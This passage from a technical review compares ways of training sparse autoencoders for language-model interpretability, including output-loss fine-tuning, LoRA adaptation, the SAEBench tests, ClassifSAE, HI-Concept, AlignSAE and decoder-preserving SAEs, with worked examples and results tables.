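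Karvonen also left the SAE unchanged and added a small trainable correction after its decoder. A low-rank linear map and a small two-layer network each achieved roughly 60% of the gain. These corrections change neither which latents are active nor their values. Output faithfulness can therefore improve considerably without changing what activates each latent or any description based on those activations.

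Adding either a linear map or a two-layer network to a fully fine-tuned SAE brought little further improvement. Karvonen takes this as a sign that fine-tuning and these corrections fix the same easily correctable error. The result for the linear map is unsurprising, because the map was applied after the decoder, which is also linear, so fine-tuning could already have learned the combination. The result for the two-layer network is better evidence, since the network could make corrections that no linear decoder can.

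In full fine-tuning, decoder weights changed more than encoder weights in three of the four SAEs Karvonen examined, which also suggests that much of the correction is to what the latents add to the reconstruction. The exception was a ReLU SAE with 16,000 latents. Shrinkage from the L1 penalty may explain part of the error in ReLU SAEs, but TopK SAEs also improved, though they have no such penalty.

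Karvonen expects the method to help circuit analysis by reducing the influence of error nodes, but did not test this. The error may not become smaller, because training can reduce its effect on the output while increasing the squared error.

### Adapting the language model instead

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, inserted a fixed SAE into the language model and trained LoRA adapters on the model to match its original output. KL divergence was the only loss. Training on 15 million tokens removed 30 to 55% of the cross-entropy increase caused by inserting Google's public SAEs into Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

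Adapting the model was faster than end-to-end training, which here meant training on KL alone. On Gemma-2-2B, a reconstruction-trained SAE with an adapted model reached a cross-entropy of 2.57 in 12 hours, compared with 243 hours for the end-to-end SAE. On Llama-3.2-1B, though, the end-to-end SAE eventually reached a lower loss. Adaptation also worked with several SAEs at once, where reconstruction errors accumulate. Inserting seven SAEs into Llama-3.1-8B gave a cross-entropy of 7.83, which adaptation reduced to 2.78.

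In Karvonen's comparison on Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuning the SAE did slightly better than adapting every layer of the model, and much better than adapting only the layers after the SAE. More importantly, fine-tuning the SAE does not change the model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability research usually studies a frozen model and that changing it may be unacceptable for some purposes. They reply that inserting an SAE already alters the model's behaviour, and that their adapters bring it closer to the original.

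The earlier film-review model shows why this reply is incomplete. Suppose an SAE preserves the star rating *t* but loses the favourable wording *s*. An adapter in the next layer could restore 95% of the model's answers by learning to use *t* instead. Deleting the latent for *t* would then change many of the adapted model's answers. This would give a clear causal explanation of the adapted model that is false of the original, which does not use the rating.

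Chen and colleagues checked for a change of pathway. On 500,000 tokens, activations after the SAE were slightly closer to the original model's in the adapted model than in the unadapted model with the same SAE. Adapting only the next layer gave 88% of the benefit of adapting all later layers, which suggests that the correction is fairly simple. These averages are some evidence against large changes of pathway, but they can't rule out a substitution like the one in the example. The improvement was also uneven, and the loss got worse on 37% of tokens.

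Their scores on a set of interpretability tests show more directly that the model changed. With adapters on all layers, the accuracy of classifiers reading a single latent rose from 0.732 to 0.760, although the SAE was unchanged. This test uses only the SAE and the activations fed into it, so the adapters must have raised the score by changing the activations that the SAE was supposed to explain.

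### The SAEBench tests

These scores come from SAEBench, a suite of eight tests described by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*. One is the customary score for recovered language-modelling loss. The other seven look at the latents:

- Automated interpretability: as in Braun and colleagues' tests, a language model's description of a latent has to predict when it is active.
- Sparse probing: this resembles Gao and colleagues' single-latent classifiers, but the test picks the latent whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept.
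- Absorption: a classifier trained on the residual stream supplies a direction for each first letter of a word. The test measures how much of that direction comes from latents other than the main ones for the letter. If the main latents contribute 3 units and the others 1, the score on that word is 0.25, and lower is better.
- RAVEL: like Chaudhary and Geiger's test, this one swaps latent values between entities to change one fact and preserve others, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan while still associating it with French.
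- Spurious correlation removal (SCR): a classifier learns to tell professors from nurses on data where all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. The test sets the latents most related to gender to zero and measures how much better the classifier then does on balanced data.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP): the test sets the latents most relevant to one class to zero, then compares the damage to that class's classifier with the damage to classifiers for other classes. If the first loses 20 points of accuracy and the others lose 5 on average, the score is 0.15.
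- Unlearning: the test forces latents associated with biology to negative values, and measures how far accuracy falls on questions about dangerous biology while other knowledge stays nearly intact.

The web introduction to the suite, *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024), defines the SCR score as

$$\frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}},$$

where the three accuracies are those of the classifier after the latents are set to zero, the original biased classifier, and a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. If they are 0.77, 0.65 and 0.95, the score is 0.12/0.30 = 0.4.

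RAVEL and unlearning test the language model's answers after an intervention on latents. SCR and TPP also intervene on latents, but they measure the effect on separate classifiers. Like sparse probing, they need only the SAE and stored activations, so a good score doesn't show that the language model uses the concept.

### How the output-trained SAEs scored

In the 500-million-token comparison, Karvonen's end-to-end SAEs had similar cross-entropy to the fine-tuned ones but did notably worse on several tests. Karvonen also fine-tuned ReLU and TopK SAEs from the SAEBench collection for 15 million tokens. The table shows the direction of the main changes, and a dash means that Karvonen doesn't highlight a change.

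| Test | End-to-end throughout | ReLU after fine-tuning | TopK after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Worse | – | – |
| RAVEL | Worse | Better | Worse |
| SCR | Worse | Worse | Better |
| TPP | Worse | Worse | Better |
| Sparse probing | – | Better | – |
| Unlearning | – | – | Worse |

The changes were substantial for ReLU SAEs but smaller and less consistent for TopK ones. Karvonen suggests that ReLU SAEs had more room to improve because they started with worse reconstructions and were subject to shrinkage. Lower cross-entropy does not guarantee better scores. When Karvonen and colleagues compared seven types of SAE, one that learns nested dictionaries of increasing size did best on several of these tests, despite slightly worse reconstruction than its closest competitors.

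Two of the tests, SCR and TPP, also turned out to be poor measures of quality. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked benchmark scores against synthetic activations whose true features were known. SCR ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones, and TPP at its standard setting had essentially no correlation with how well an SAE had recovered the features. On a real model, when the tests removed 500 latents, both scores fell as training continued. Chanin recommends against using either test.

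This may explain why the SCR and TPP results are hard to reconcile. Fine-tuning raised both scores for TopK SAEs from the SAEBench collection but modestly lowered them for those in the 500-million-token comparison. RAVEL is much more repeatable. When Chanin ran it five times on the same SAE, the standard deviation was only 0.001 on an average score of 0.706. But RAVEL requires a real language model, so Chanin could not compare it with known features. Chanin also did not audit the absorption score. The main evidence against end-to-end training is therefore the RAVEL and absorption results.

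### Why end-to-end training scored lower

The KL loss rules out shuffling activations, and Karvonen suggests that the resulting correlations within each batch may have harmed the features. However, the reconstruction-only SAEs in the same comparison also trained without shuffling, so the correlations can explain those SAEs' higher scores only if they do more harm when the loss includes KL. Karvonen also fine-tuned SAEs with batches of 2 and 32 texts, and their SAEBench scores hardly differed. This is evidence against the explanation, but the fine-tuning lasted only 25 million tokens, so the result may not hold for a full training run.

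Another possibility is that the tests favor SAEs that learn tidy human concepts, while end-to-end SAEs learn the less tidy variables that the model uses. Karvonen raises this as a limitation of the benchmark, and it is a serious concern for absorption, because a classifier can find a word's first letter in the activations whether or not the model uses it. An earlier version of the absorption measure also checked whether the latents involved affected the model's spelling. Karvonen and colleagues dropped this check so that the test would work at later layers, where the model has already moved the information to another token.

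The objection is weaker for RAVEL, which tests the model's own answers. A supervised method that learns its directions from the interventions scored 0.87 on Gemma-2-2B. If the model stored a city's country and language in one inseparable variable, no method could change one and preserve the other, so the two are largely separable at that layer. A low RAVEL score therefore suggests a shortcoming in the dictionary, unless the supervised method succeeded through pathways that the model does not normally use.

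This makes it plausible that end-to-end training learned worse features for at least some purposes. The result is also consistent with Huang and colleagues' finding that SAEs trained on KL alone plateaued from around 72 million tokens. Karvonen's final stage uses far fewer tokens and starts from features already learned by reconstruction.

The fine-tuned and end-to-end SAEs finished training on the same combined loss and reached similar cross-entropy, but their benchmark scores differed. The combined loss included reconstruction at the SAE's own layer, but this term evidently wasn't enough to determine which features the SAE learned, and the order in which training introduced the losses also mattered.

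## Training with task labels or the model's own answers

Task-supervised training can use labels in place of the language model's later layers. This takes much less compute than end-to-end training but weakens the link between the dictionary and the model's computation. Le Bail and colleagues' ClassifSAE shows the effect of the labels fairly clearly because it adds only two terms to the loss of an ordinary TopK SAE.

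### How ClassifSAE works

The method starts from a language model that already classifies texts, for example by sorting news articles into world, sports, business and science. The SAE receives one activation per text. In models that generate text, this activation comes from the token just before the label, and in encoder models such as BERT, from a special token used for classification. The activation contains information about the whole text, so a latent can represent a property of the whole text.

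The SAE has twice as many latents as the activation has dimensions, and 10 are active on each text. Training reserves a small group of latents, $z_{\text{class}}$, for the task. A linear classifier *g* reads only this group and learns to repeat the language model's predicted label, while the remaining latents help with reconstruction. After training, Le Bail and colleagues keep the reserved latents as their concepts and set all the others to zero. Written out in full, the loss is

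$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1\left(\frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\|x-\bar{x}\|_2^2} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}\right) + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{CE}(g(z_{\text{class}}), c) + \lambda_3\sum_j\sum_{n\notin I_j}|z_{n,j}|.$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation in the batch, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is an auxiliary loss against dead latents, and *c* is the model's predicted label. The last term penalises latents that are active on too many texts. For each latent *j*, the set $I_j$ contains the texts in the batch on which it is most active, up to a chosen share of the batch. The penalty applies to the latent's activations on all other texts. Le Bail and colleagues use batches of 500 texts and a share of 10%, so if a latent is active on 80 texts in a batch, the penalty applies to its 30 weakest activations.

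This penalty discourages the dictionary from using a single latent for a common concept. If half of a set of film reviews is positive, a single latent for "positive" would be active on half the texts and incur a large penalty. Covering the positive reviews without any penalty would take at least five latents, even if the language model uses a single variable for sentiment.

The weights $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ are 0.01, 1 and 0.01. With four equally common classes, a classifier that gives each class equal probability has a cross-entropy of about 1.39. An SAE that always outputs the average activation has a relative reconstruction error of 1, which adds 0.01 to the loss after weighting. At the start of training, the label term is therefore more than a hundred times as large as the reconstruction term.

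### Why the labels don't reach the decoder

The large weight on the label loss doesn't change the fact that a classifier on the latents sends no gradient to the decoder. Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the reconstruction error and $V = \|x - \bar{x}\|_2^2$. Leaving out the auxiliary loss, the gradient for an active latent's decoder direction on one text is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial d_i} = -\frac{2\lambda_1}{V}\,z_i\,e,$$

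which is the usual reconstruction gradient multiplied by a constant. The gradient for the value of an active reserved latent has three parts:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} = -\frac{2\lambda_1}{V}\,d_i\cdot e \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_k\big(p_k - \mathbb{1}[k=c]\big)\,v_{ki} \;+\; \lambda_3\, r_i.$$

In the second part, $p_k$ is the probability that *g* gives to class *k*, and $v_{ki}$ is the weight of latent *i* in the score for that class. In the third, $r_i$ is 1 if the activation-rate penalty applies to this activation and 0 otherwise. Gradients from all three parts reach the encoder. The low weight on reconstruction doesn't slow the decoder's training much, because Adam divides each parameter's steps by the recent size of its gradients.

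Researchers intervene on the model with decoder directions. Training these directions only for reconstruction is less reassuring than it may seem, because for a given set of latent values, the decoder that minimises squared error is a linear regression of the activations on those values. Each direction therefore includes anything in the activation that varies with its latent and that the other latents don't account for.

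The film-review model from the first section shows how this can mislead. Its activation is (*s*, *t*, *u*). The model uses the favourable wording *s* but not the star rating *t*, which agrees with *s* on 95% of reviews. Suppose positive and negative values are equally common, and the label loss produces a single latent that is active exactly when *t* is 1. The average of *s* is 0.95 when *t* is 1 and 0.05 when *t* is 0, so reconstruction gives the latent the direction (0.9, 1, 0), up to scale, and an offset of (0.05, 0, 0).

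With this reconstruction, the model gives its normal answer on 95% of reviews. Setting the latent to zero changes the reconstructed *s* from 0.95 to 0.05, which flips the answer on every review where the latent was active. The dictionary does well on both measures, although its only latent tracks a variable that the model never uses. The mistake shows up on the 5% of reviews where the wording and the rating disagree. It would also show up if the dictionary had another latent for *s*, because regression would then leave (0, 1, 0) for the rating latent, and removing that latent would change nothing.

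Other methods that learn directions from labels have the same weakness. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) warns that a direction learned by a linear classifier may mix the intended concept with correlated factors.

### Two methods that do train the decoder

Le Bail and colleagues compare ClassifSAE with two older methods that send a loss through the model's later layers. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) introduced ConceptSHAP and completeness, a measure of how sufficient a set of concepts is for explaining the model's predictions. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) also treats completeness as separate from reconstruction error, so a set of concepts can reproduce the outputs without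 reproducing the activation.

In the version that Le Bail and colleagues tested, each concept is a vector, and its value is the activation's dot product with that vector, or zero if the product is below a threshold. A two-layer network turns the concept values back into an activation. Training uses an output loss limited to the task's classes, so that the later layers give the same answer for this activation as for the original.

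Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, object that a concept can predict an answer without causing it, as the star rating does in the film-review model. Their method, HI-Concept, adds a squared reconstruction error and a term that rewards concepts for affecting the answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cau}} = -\sum_{i}\sum_{x}\big|\,\psi(\hat{x}_{\setminus i}) - \psi(\hat{x})\,\big|.$$

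Here $\psi$ stands for the later layers, which return class probabilities, and $\hat{x}_{\setminus i}$ is the reconstruction after removing concept *i*. On film reviews classified by BERT, removing a concept changed the accuracy of the recovered predictions by 9.47 percentage points on average, compared with 0.06 for ConceptSHAP.

The gradient of this term reaches the decoder, so training can raise a concept's impact in two ways. It can find a concept that the model relies on, or it can change the decoder so that removing the concept moves the reconstruction across a decision boundary. The squared error limits such changes to the decoder, but a large impact after training isn't independent evidence that the unmodified model depends on the concept.

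### Results on seven models

Le Bail and colleagues used seven language models, from BERT with 110 million parameters to Llama 3.1 Instruct with 8 billion. They fine-tuned the five smaller models separately for each task. For the two largest, they kept the original weights and learned a prompt for each task. The four datasets cover news topics (AG News), film reviews (IMDB), offensive tweets and the sentiment of tweets. They set every method to find 20 concepts. For the plain TopK SAE, they selected the 20 latents using a classifier fitted after training.

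The table shows averages over the four datasets. "Recovered" is the percentage of texts for which the model predicts the same label from the reconstruction as from the original activation. "Flips" is the percentage of predictions that change when one concept is set to zero, among texts where that concept was active.

| Model | Recovered: plain SAE | Recovered: ClassifSAE | Recovered: HI-Concept | Flips: plain SAE | Flips: ClassifSAE | Flips: HI-Concept |
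|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 97.4 | 97.7 | 99.3 | 2.0 | 9.9 | 29.7 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 99.7 | 3.4 | 14.0 | 33.8 |
| Pythia-410M | 95.5 | 97.0 | 99.4 | 2.0 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Pythia-1B | 98.1 | 95.9 | 99.5 | 4.3 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| GPT-J | 94.5 | 97.1 | 99.4 | 9.0 | 12.0 | 26.2 |
| Mistral | 91.3 | 95.9 | 99.0 | 11.6 | 11.3 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 88.9 | 96.4 | 98.3 | 16.0 | 17.6 | 7.3 |

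HI-Concept recovered the most predictions on every model and flipped the most on six, but its training optimises both quantities. ClassifSAE's training never runs the later layers, so its 96 to 98% recovery is better evidence of output faithfulness, at least for the top label. The large gains over the plain SAE on Mistral and Llama suggest that supervision gathers information the model needs into the reserved latents.

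However, recovery alone is a weak test of concepts. Independent component analysis, an older method whose components are active on every text, recovered over 99% of predictions on the five smaller models, but removing one component usually flipped less than 4% of predictions.

Some of HI-Concept's flip rates also look too high to describe the model. When DeBERTa classified news, removing a concept flipped 81% of predictions on average, even though about five of the 20 concepts were active on a typical article. If these figures reflected the model's reasoning, most articles would contain several pieces of evidence that were each necessary for the prediction. HI-Concept's decoder seems more likely to have learned a fragile code, in which removing almost any part changes the answer.

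Supervision did not help everywhere. On Pythia-1B, recovered predictions fell from 98.1% to 95.9%, and on Mistral, flips stayed about the same. Across the 28 pairs of model and dataset, ClassifSAE had fewer flips than the plain SAE in 8 and recovered fewer predictions in 7. In some of those 8, the plain SAE had damaged the model's predictions before anyone removed a concept. On tweet sentiment with Llama, for example, the plain SAE recovered only 70.5% of predictions and had a flip rate of 29%, compared with 93% and 20% for ClassifSAE. A poor reconstruction may lie close to a decision boundary, where small changes flip the answer.

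That explanation doesn't cover GPT-J on film reviews, where the plain SAE recovered 98.9% of predictions but had three times as many flips as ClassifSAE. On the same dataset with Pythia-1B, supervision raised flips from 0.4% to 17.9% and lowered recovery from 99.6% to 94.0%. The concepts therefore became more influential but less complete. Le Bail and colleagues used only one random seed per method, so small differences like the one on Mistral mean little.

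Le Bail and colleagues measured a concept's coherence by using a separate model to convert the texts that activate it into vectors, then averaging the similarity between them. On a standardised scale, ClassifSAE averaged between 0.35 and 0.47 depending on the model, compared with 0.06 to 0.31 for the plain SAE and 0.06 to 0.20 for HI-Concept. The detailed results include four exceptions to this improvement, three of them on film reviews, although Le Bail and colleagues describe it as consistent across every model and task. Like automated interpretability scores, this measure can't show that the language model uses a latent.

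All of these experiments used activations from just before the final transformer block, or from the last layer before the classifier in encoder models. Little computation remains after that point, so information that predicts the answer is more likely to determine it. When Le Bail and colleagues moved ClassifSAE to earlier layers of two models, it generally recovered fewer predictions.

ClassifSAE's practical advantage is its short training time. For news topics with Llama, it trained in 14 minutes, compared with 84 for HI-Concept and 46 for ConceptSHAP.

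### Separating the classifier from the penalty

ClassifSAE adds both a classifier and an activation-rate penalty to the plain SAE, so Le Bail and colleagues also tested each addition separately on Pythia-1B with news articles. With the classifier, removing a concept changed the predicted probabilities substantially more. The penalty increased coherence, which was highest with the penalty alone. The gain in influence therefore comes from the labels, but most of the gain in coherence comes from limiting how often latents are active, which any SAE could do without labels.

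Supervision may have increased influence by finding better features, or by gathering information that the plain SAE spread over several similar latents. If two latents carry the same information, removing only one has little effect.

A further test on the same model and dataset supports the second explanation. Le Bail and colleagues assigned each concept to the class on which it was most active, then removed each class's concepts in stages, starting with the most active. At first, accuracy fell much less with the plain SAE than with ClassifSAE. Once all the concepts for a class had been removed, accuracy had fallen by about the same amount with both. As a group, the plain SAE's concepts were therefore about as important as ClassifSAE's, and supervision mainly made the concepts less redundant. This helps someone who wants a short list of influential concepts, but it doesn't show that the individual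 latents match the model's variables more closely.

### Human labels and predicted labels

The same loss can use human labels instead of the model's predictions. The choice matters more when the model is less accurate. In the experiments by Le Bail and colleagues, Pythia-1B correctly classified 94.1% of test news articles but identified the correct sentiment for only 71.7% of tweets. The two targets would therefore differ on about 6% of the articles and 28% of the tweets. They probably differ less on the texts used to fine-tune the model.

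One news report in the study by Le Bail and colleagues describes Lithuania's basketball team defeating the United States at the Olympics. Its human label is sports, but Pythia-1B classified it as world news. Three of ClassifSAE's reserved latents were active, two associated with sports and one with world events. The world-events latent responded strongly to the name of the news agency AFP, which often appears in articles about world events. This seems to explain the mistake, but the evidence comes from a gradient-based attribution method that the researchers describe as noisy.

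Training on the human label would have pushed the world-events latent toward zero on articles like this one and strengthened the sports latents. The resulting dictionary might classify the article correctly while hiding why the model misclassified it. Human labels can bring in information that the model has but does not use, as well as annotators' mistakes and conventions, which the model may not share.

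Predicted labels avoid these problems because they are the model's own answers. Training on them can still produce a latent for something that merely accompanies an answer, like the star rating, because the labels don't show how the model reached it. They also leave out the model's confidence, so a prediction made with a probability of 51% counts as much as one made with 99%. An output loss distinguishes the two.

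Researchers can also train a dictionary without labels, then compare its latents with both the task labels and the model's own answers. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) trained an ordinary TopK SAE on a BERT model that classifies news. For each latent, their tool counts the predicted and true labels of the articles that activate it. Users can then search for latents that are often active when, for example, the model mistakes a science article for business news.

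In a pilot study with five doctoral students, some participants found latents associated with many errors but thought the model's errors were reasonable. They couldn't tell whether the model or the human label was wrong from the short excerpts on screen. The rankings are only correlations, but labels can't distort this dictionary because it was trained without them.

### Assigning a concept to each latent

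ClassifSAE's labels apply to the reserved group as a whole, so researchers still have to work out what each latent stands for. Other methods name the latents in advance. *AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) did this with a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on invented biographies of 1,000 people. The SAE had 10,000 ordinary latents and one extra latent, or slot, for each of six relations, such as birth city, university and employer. These relations were the concepts, and the answers to questions about them were facts about each person.

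Training began with reconstruction alone and then added three losses. One is a cross-entropy loss that trains the correct slot to be the most active. Another penalises correlation between the slots and the ordinary latents. The third trains a small network to predict the first token of the correct answer from the value of the correct slot. Because this value is a single number, the slot can reduce the third loss only by encoding information about the answer in how strongly it is active. The SAE could easily learn such a code even if the language model doesn't use one.

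Yang and colleagues tested the slots by adding the decoder direction of a different relation's slot to the activation while the model answered a question. An intervention succeeded if the model gave the correct answer for that other relation about the same person. For example, a question about a birth date produced the name of the person's university. At the middle layer that worked best, the success rate was 85% in the detailed results, although the abstract reports 94.8%. This is much stronger evidence than a classifier's accuracy, because the answers came from the model's own stored knowledge. Making the intervention five times as strong reduced the success rate to 23%.

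The experiments also show that tracking a relation and controlling it are different properties:

| Version | Correct slot most active | Successful interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 91% | 85% |
| Without the penalty on correlation | 69% | 5% |
| Without the answer loss | 17% | 72% |
| Full method, two-step questions | 100% | 8% |

The first three rows of the middle column show results on question wordings not used in training, where guessing would give 17%. Each version was tested at its own best intervention strength, which was 50 times as high for the version without the answer loss as for the full method.

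The failure without the correlation penalty fits the gradient argument. None of the three added losses gives the decoder a direct gradient. If ordinary latents also carry the relation, the reconstruction loss can assign the relation's direction to them and leave the slot with a direction that has little effect. The slot still tracks the relation because its encoder has learned the label.

The last row is for questions such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?", with slots for 20 relations. The correct slot was the most active at every step, but interventions rarely changed the answer as intended. Interventions on an ordinary SAE worked even less often, no more than 3% of the time. Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to attention, because the model also uses information from earlier positions, which an intervention at one position doesn't change.

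They also acknowledge that the one-to-one match between slots and relations comes from the training and need not reflect how the model organises the information. One of their tests supports this caution. Skipping the reconstruction-only stage raised reconstruction error by about 60%, but the correct slot was still the most active on 97% of held-out questions, compared with 95% for the full method. A good match between slots and labels is therefore weak evidence of the dictionary's quality.

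Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, assigned each SAE latent to a syntactic concept, meaning a word in a particular position in the sentence. Their sentences all had the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations that could be subject or object and five verbs. The SAE therefore had 159 latents, one for each possible subject, object and verb. They applied a cross-entropy loss to the encoder's output before the ReLU, which trained the encoder to give equal weight to the three concepts in each sentence.

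They measured how often a latent was more active on a sentence containing its concept than on one without it. For three language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters, the supervised SAEs scored at least 99.4%, compared with 94 to 98% for TopK SAEs, and reconstructed the activations slightly better. For three sentence-embedding models, the supervised SAEs again scored higher but reconstructed the activations slightly worse.

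Supervision therefore need not worsen reconstruction much when the labels cover everything that varies in the data. Complete labels are available for artificial sentences but not for ordinary text. The results also do not show that the models use these 159 concepts separately, because the score closely matches the training objective and Zhang and McCoy did not test the SAEs by intervention.

Under Zhang and McCoy's theory, a model represents a sentence by combining a vector for each word with a vector for its role. "Actor as subject" and "actor as object" would then share a component, but the supervised dictionary lists them as two unrelated latents. Zhang and McCoy also built SAEs directly from a fitted version of this theory, without training the SAEs, and these scored between 95% and nearly 100%. A dictionary can therefore have an accurate latent for each label even if the model's underlying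 structure is simpler.

Training can produce a latent that predicts its label accurately but misleads about how the model works. The model may encode the labeled concept without using it, or it may use a variable that groups cases differently from the label.

Some recent methods for images use labels at a different stage or take them from a different source. *CASL* (2026) trains an SAE on an image generator without labels, then learns a linear map from the SAE's latents to human concepts and tests the result by intervention. The labels therefore don't affect the dictionary. *Concept-SAE* (2025) trains concept units for a vision model on labels from a separate vision-language model, so the vision-language model's errors or biases can enter the explanation of the vision model. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) fixes the sparse structure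 of the code in advance and trains only the decoder. Labels then determine which concepts are present, and there is no encoder that could learn to divide the data into different concepts.

The language-model experiments all tested supervised dictionaries on the kind of task used to train them. Le Bail and colleagues used new texts from the same datasets, Yang and colleagues new wordings of the same questions, and Zhang and McCoy new combinations of the same words. None of these tests would reveal whether a dictionary had lost features needed for another task. The risk of losing them is greatest for a method like ClassifSAE, which gives reconstruction a small weight and then discards every latent outside the reserved group.

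## Weighting reconstruction toward chosen tasks or the next layer

Some training methods lie between plain reconstruction and training on labels. They keep some form of reconstruction but change which errors count most or which latents take part. Even loss weights that decrease gradually from one feature to the next can make a model drop some features completely. One of Bal's toy models had to store 32 features in 8 dimensions, and its loss weighted each feature's error 10% less than the previous feature's. The model represented the first 22 features well and dropped the last 10, although the loss penalised errors on all 32.

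Weighting can also help recover the features themselves. An ordinary SAE reconstructs activations, in which the model has already mixed its features together. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows that reconstructing activations differs from reconstructing features, except when the features are extremely sparse, and that reweighting the loss narrows the gap. Other methods weight errors by how much they affect a set of tasks, the next layer or the output.

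### Keeping variables readable

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) weights reconstruction errors by how much they affect linear predictors of variables from the activations. "Decoder" in the title means such a predictor, not the SAE's own decoder. A linear predictor newly fitted to the reconstructions should predict a variable as well as one fitted to the original activations.

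Let the rows of a matrix *X* be the activations at *n* tokens, and let the target *y* give one number for each token, such as 1 for tokens in French text and 0 for the rest. Ridge regression chooses the weights *w* that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{n}\|Xw - y\|_2^2 + \lambda\|w\|_2^2,$$

where the second term discourages large weights. Its predictions are $K_X y$, with

$$K_X = X(X^\top X + n\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top.$$

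This matrix is the ridge-prediction operator. It turns any target into the predictions that the best ridge regression on *X* would make. The distortion for a target is the squared difference between the predictions from the original activations and those from the reconstructions:

$$d(y) = \|K_X y - K_{\hat{X}}\, y\|_2^2.$$

Averaging over a distribution of targets gives a single number,

$$D^2 = \mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma\,(K_X - K_{\hat{X}})^\top(K_X - K_{\hat{X}})\big), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[yy^\top].$$

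If $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, all directions of *y* count equally. A researcher can instead declare some tasks in advance by giving their targets more weight. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\frac{\|X-\hat{X}\|_F^2}{\|X\|_F^2} + \gamma R + \text{sparsity},$$

where *R* is the distortion relative to the size of the original predictions, estimated from a sample of targets. Because *R* depends on the reconstruction, its gradient reaches the SAE's decoder as well as its encoder, unlike that of ClassifSAE's label loss.

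Two dictionaries can have the same squared error and L0 but make their errors on different activations. Suppose two tokens have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and $\lambda$ is 0.5. One dictionary reconstructs the first activation as (1.5, 0) and the second exactly. Another reconstructs the first exactly and the second as (0, 1.5). Both use one latent per token.

| Error in | Squared error | L0 | Distortion for target (1, 0) | Distortion for target (0, 1) |
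|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.25 | 1 | 0.037 | 0 |
| Second token | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.037 |

With the original activations, ridge regression predicts 0.5 for the token whose target is 1. Lengthening that token's activation to 1.5 raises the prediction to 2.25/3.25, or about 0.69, a squared difference of 0.037. Each dictionary preserves a variable that the other distorts, and Deshpande proves that such pairs exist for every positive $\lambda$. When tasks are weighted evenly, both dictionaries have the same distortion, so only an uneven weighting gives a reason to prefer one.

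### Which directions survive

To find out what the distortion term keeps when a dictionary can't keep everything, Deshpande considers a simpler problem that ignores sparsity and limits only the reconstruction's rank, its number of independent directions. Omitting a direction with variance *v* adds *v* to the squared error per token. It adds

$$\left(\frac{v}{v+\lambda}\right)^2$$

to the even-weighted distortion. This cost levels off at 1, because extra variance hardly helps once a variable is easy to read. But it still rises with variance, so training on the even-weighted distortion keeps directions in the same order as squared error, from the highest variance down.

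Choosing tasks multiplies each direction's loss by a weight, which can change how the directions rank. In the earlier three-coordinate example, the variances are 9, 1 and 4, and only the second coordinate affects the model's output. The table applies both losses to this example, with $\lambda$ = 1 and room for one direction. The last two columns show how much weight another coordinate needs to replace the first when the first has weight 1.

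| Coordinate | Cost in squared error | Cost in distortion | Weight needed under squared error | Weight needed under distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 0.81 | – | – |
| Second | 1 | 0.25 | 9 | 3.24 |
| Third | 4 | 0.64 | 2.25 | 1.27 |

The distortion loss can recover the second coordinate with less weight because it rewards the first coordinate's high variance less. The researcher still has to declare that the model uses the second coordinate, since the loss does not detect this. The calculation also assumes that each declared target depends on a single coordinate; otherwise, the best solution can mix directions.

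The distortion term can't replace reconstruction error. Deshpande proves that distortion is zero for all targets exactly when $XX^\top = \hat{X}\hat{X}^\top$, that is, when the reconstructions are a rotation or reflection of the original activations. In the film-review model, for example, a dictionary could swap the favourable wording *s* and the star rating *t*. A newly fitted predictor could still recover both variables. But the model's next layer has fixed weights, so it would use the rating in place of the wording, and the model's answer would change on 5% of reviews. The loss includes squared error because it penalises this swap.

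### Results of decoder-preserving training

Deshpande tested declared tasks on synthetic data with known sparse features. The tasks combined some low-amplitude features, and the test used new combinations of the same features. Training with the declared weighting reduced median distortion on these tasks by 25.3% compared with reconstruction-only training, without increasing squared error, and it helped in all ten runs. However, it gave only 14.1% less distortion than a control that scrambled the declared targets across examples, so perhaps half of the gain did not depend on declaring the right tasks. The gain stayed between 23.9% and 26.6% over a 16-fold range of weights, without the sharp threshold of the rank-limited problem.

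Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 small. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, of which about 32 were active per token. The two SAEs in a pair had the same starting weights and training text, but only one was trained with the distortion term. On new text, the term reduced distortion by 10.6 to 11.4%, and squared error also fell slightly. Weighting the term more heavily reduced distortion by 24% but raised squared error by 7%. The term requires no labels or pass through the later layers, but it lengthened each training step by about 21%.

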